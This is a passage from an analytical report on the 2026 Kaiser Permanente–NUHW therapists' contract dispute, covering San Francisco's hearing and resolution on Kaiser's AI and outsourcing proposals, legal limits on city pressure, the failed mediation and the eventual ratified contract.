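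NUHW does not seem to have answered this charge directly. In late July it blamed the deadlock on three of Kaiser's contract demands, but that does not explain why the union could not meet in July. Its bargaining committee of working clinicians may have struggled to find four consecutive days in summer. The union also had a tactical reason to wait, though there is no evidence that this was why it did. On 30 June, the day before Kaiser's complaint, the San Francisco supervisors had scheduled their hearing for 21 July, and NUHW would have wanted to begin mediation after the publicity.

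The delay probably cost the clinicians little. Kaiser's estimate implies a raise worth about $590 a month, so six more weeks without it would come to roughly $800. They lost that money only if mediation in July would have produced a contract, which mediation in August did not.

### The hearing of 21 July

The supervisors voted 11 to 0 to hold the hearing as a Committee of the Whole, in which the full board sits as a committee. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Motion No. M26-56* (2026), the hearing was to examine how Kaiser's proposals could affect residents, city employees enrolled in Kaiser, Kaiser's clinicians and professional standards. The supervisors asked the chief executives of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and The Permanente Medical Group to report, along with representatives of NUHW, but neither executive came.

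San Francisco had a direct interest because it buys coverage from Kaiser. KQED reported that the city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 for more than 39,000 employees and retirees. Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* puts the number of city and county employees at 69,000, which may include family members. The premiums average about $13,000 per employee or retiree, which is plausible if many also cover a spouse or children.

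Three Kaiser therapists addressed the contract demands. Molly Parsons said the outsourcing proposal contradicted Kaiser's advertising, which promises patients that their doctors, pharmacists and therapists work together. She called Kaiser's integrated model "excellent" and asked why Kaiser wanted to separate mental health care from it. Tianna Lui, who works in San Francisco, said LGBTQ+ patients had told her they "waited forever" to find a clinician with her background. She said screening without a human made a good match harder to find. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, from the union's bargaining committee, said she had seen AI make errors in patient care. KQED did not identify the tool. If she meant the E-visit, it is probably not AI.

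The outside witnesses included leaders of the National Association of Social Workers and the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for talk therapy. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the network, predicted that replacing therapists would save Kaiser money at first but cost it more later. This is possible because untreated patients can end up in emergency rooms, but nobody has published an estimate for Kaiser.

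Kaiser sent the board a letter on 16 July instead of a witness. Kaiser wrote that AI does not make clinical decisions, replace licensed clinicians or provide therapy in their place. Its absence annoyed several supervisors. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, said the absence suggested that "the picture that's being painted by the workers is pretty accurate". Chyanne Chen, who had called the hearing after complaints from patients and Kaiser employees, told CalMatters that it left many of her questions unanswered.

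Mandelman's inference is weak because Kaiser had a reasonable motive for staying away. Mediation was three weeks off, and anything its executives said about the contract could have come up there. But Kaiser could have sent someone to discuss only patient care. The hearing produced a useful record of the clinicians' complaints, but it couldn't test them well without a Kaiser witness.

### What the supervisors asked Kaiser to do

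The board adopted Chen's resolution unanimously on 1 September. According to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026), it calls on Kaiser to do two things:

- drop the proposals known as the "Terrible Three"; and
- bargain in good faith towards a contract that leaves its mental health clinicians with "appropriate clinical authority" and protects "the integrity of Kaiser's integrated healthcare system".

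The union used the slogan "Terrible Three" for three provisions, which Becker's Behavioral Health lists. The first would give Kaiser total authority over how it uses AI and leave out the Southern California wording. The second would replace a ban on layoffs caused by subcontracting with language that allows them and sets severance pay. The third would give Kaiser sole discretion over its models of care.

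The three demands on the supervisors' list differ from the three operational proposals that Kaiser had made a condition of any deal. The list covers outside providers but omits the appointment ratio and preparation time. Kaiser could have withdrawn all three demands on the list and still disagreed with the union over how many patients a therapist sees in a week.

News reports described the resolution loosely. The supervisors asked Kaiser to change its contract proposals, and their two requests would not have required it to switch off the E-visit or stop recording therapy sessions, but Local News Matters reported that the board had urged Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser's use of AI in mental health* (2026) describes one of the three demands as permission to refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms, which seems to merge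 the AI and outsourcing provisions. Becker's Behavioral Health was probably mistaken in reporting that Kaiser said it uses AI to screen patients. The sentence closely follows the union's press release, and in a statement in the same article Kaiser denies that the E-visit uses AI to make clinical decisions.

Kaiser also said in the statement that it had developed the E-visit "with input from therapists and NUHW representatives", a claim that matters for the unfair labor practice charge. If this is true, the union will find it harder to say that the E-visit took it by surprise. But giving input is not bargaining, and Kaiser did not say who these representatives were or what they had agreed to.

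### What outside pressure could change

The resolution does not bind Kaiser. A city has no power to set the terms of a private employer's labour contract, and federal law also limits the indirect pressure it can apply. In *Golden State Transit* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against Los Angeles for refusing to renew a taxi company's franchise unless the company settled a strike. San Francisco could not, for example, have withheld a building permit until Kaiser accepted the union's AI clause.

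The city has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The Supreme Court held in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993) that a public body may set labour conditions when it is buying for itself rather than regulating. San Francisco could therefore decide that a health plan with too few therapists was poor value and look for another. The two requests in the resolution do not include a threat to switch. Switching would also have been difficult, because tens of thousands of people would have had to change doctors. The premiums are a large expense for the city but less than 1 percent of Kaiser's annual revenue, which is above $100 billion.

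The San Francisco Board of Supervisors had also unanimously passed a resolution on mental health care at Kaiser in April 2019, while clinicians were voting on an open-ended strike. The resolution called for no more than one new patient for every five return appointments, return visits within ten business days, outside resolution of staffing disputes and an eventual end to outsourcing. Kaiser lobbied against it, according to NUHW's *SF Supervisors approve mental health resolution as political pressure builds against Kaiser*.

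The results were mixed. Kaiser's therapists went on strike again that December, and Kaiser did not phase out outsourcing. The one-to-five ratio and the ten-day rule were both in force by the end of 2022, but it is hard to credit the board with either because NUHW had also pursued them in bargaining and in the legislature.

NUHW hoped for more in 2026. Lui called the new resolution "important validation that the public stands with us". The union also publicised a resolution the California Democratic Party passed in August, saying that AI in mental health care must "support and augment, rather than replace" clinicians' judgement. This wording is close to the Southern California clause, and NUHW presented the resolution as a sign that major institutions were turning against Kaiser's use of AI. The party named Kaiser as a company using these tools but took no position on the contract. Democrats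 hold most seats in the state legislature, so the party's resolution may matter more for future laws than it did for the talks.

In early September, Kaiser told Becker's Behavioral Health that it disagreed with the union's description of its services and wanted a fair agreement, much as it had said before the supervisors' vote.

Another strike was a more concrete threat. By 1 September NUHW's members had authorised a three-day walkout, though the union had not set a date. The nurses who had struck in sympathy in March were now in a contract dispute of their own. They had met Kaiser five times in July, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026). Vinasco's *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (2026) reported that on the day of the San Francisco vote they planned pickets across California over staffing and AI. Kaiser had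 to consider that the therapists and nurses might next strike together, which would have disrupted its hospitals far more than a strike by the therapists alone.

### From failed mediation to a ratified contract

NUHW reported on 1 September that the four days of mediation had brought no progress and that the two sides had set no further dates. The union gave no details, which is unsurprising because mediation is usually confidential. Kaiser does not seem to have published its own account.

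The two sides reached an agreement within the next three months, and the clinicians ratified it by late November. If the union's description of the four-year contract is right, Kaiser gave up much of what the supervisors had asked it to withdraw.

The supervisors did not necessarily cause this. In the same months, Kaiser faced the authorised strike, the nurses' negotiations and the state's investigation of its triage system. It had also entered a second year without the changes it wanted to therapists' schedules. Any of these could have influenced Kaiser, as could concessions by the union.

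Kaiser seems to have won the contract length it wanted, since in February the union had proposed raises over three years. The ratification also came too late for the pay schedule Kaiser had offered in August, which gave clinicians a 4.5 percent raise in October 2026 only if they had ratified by then. Either Kaiser changed that condition or the clinicians lost the October raise.
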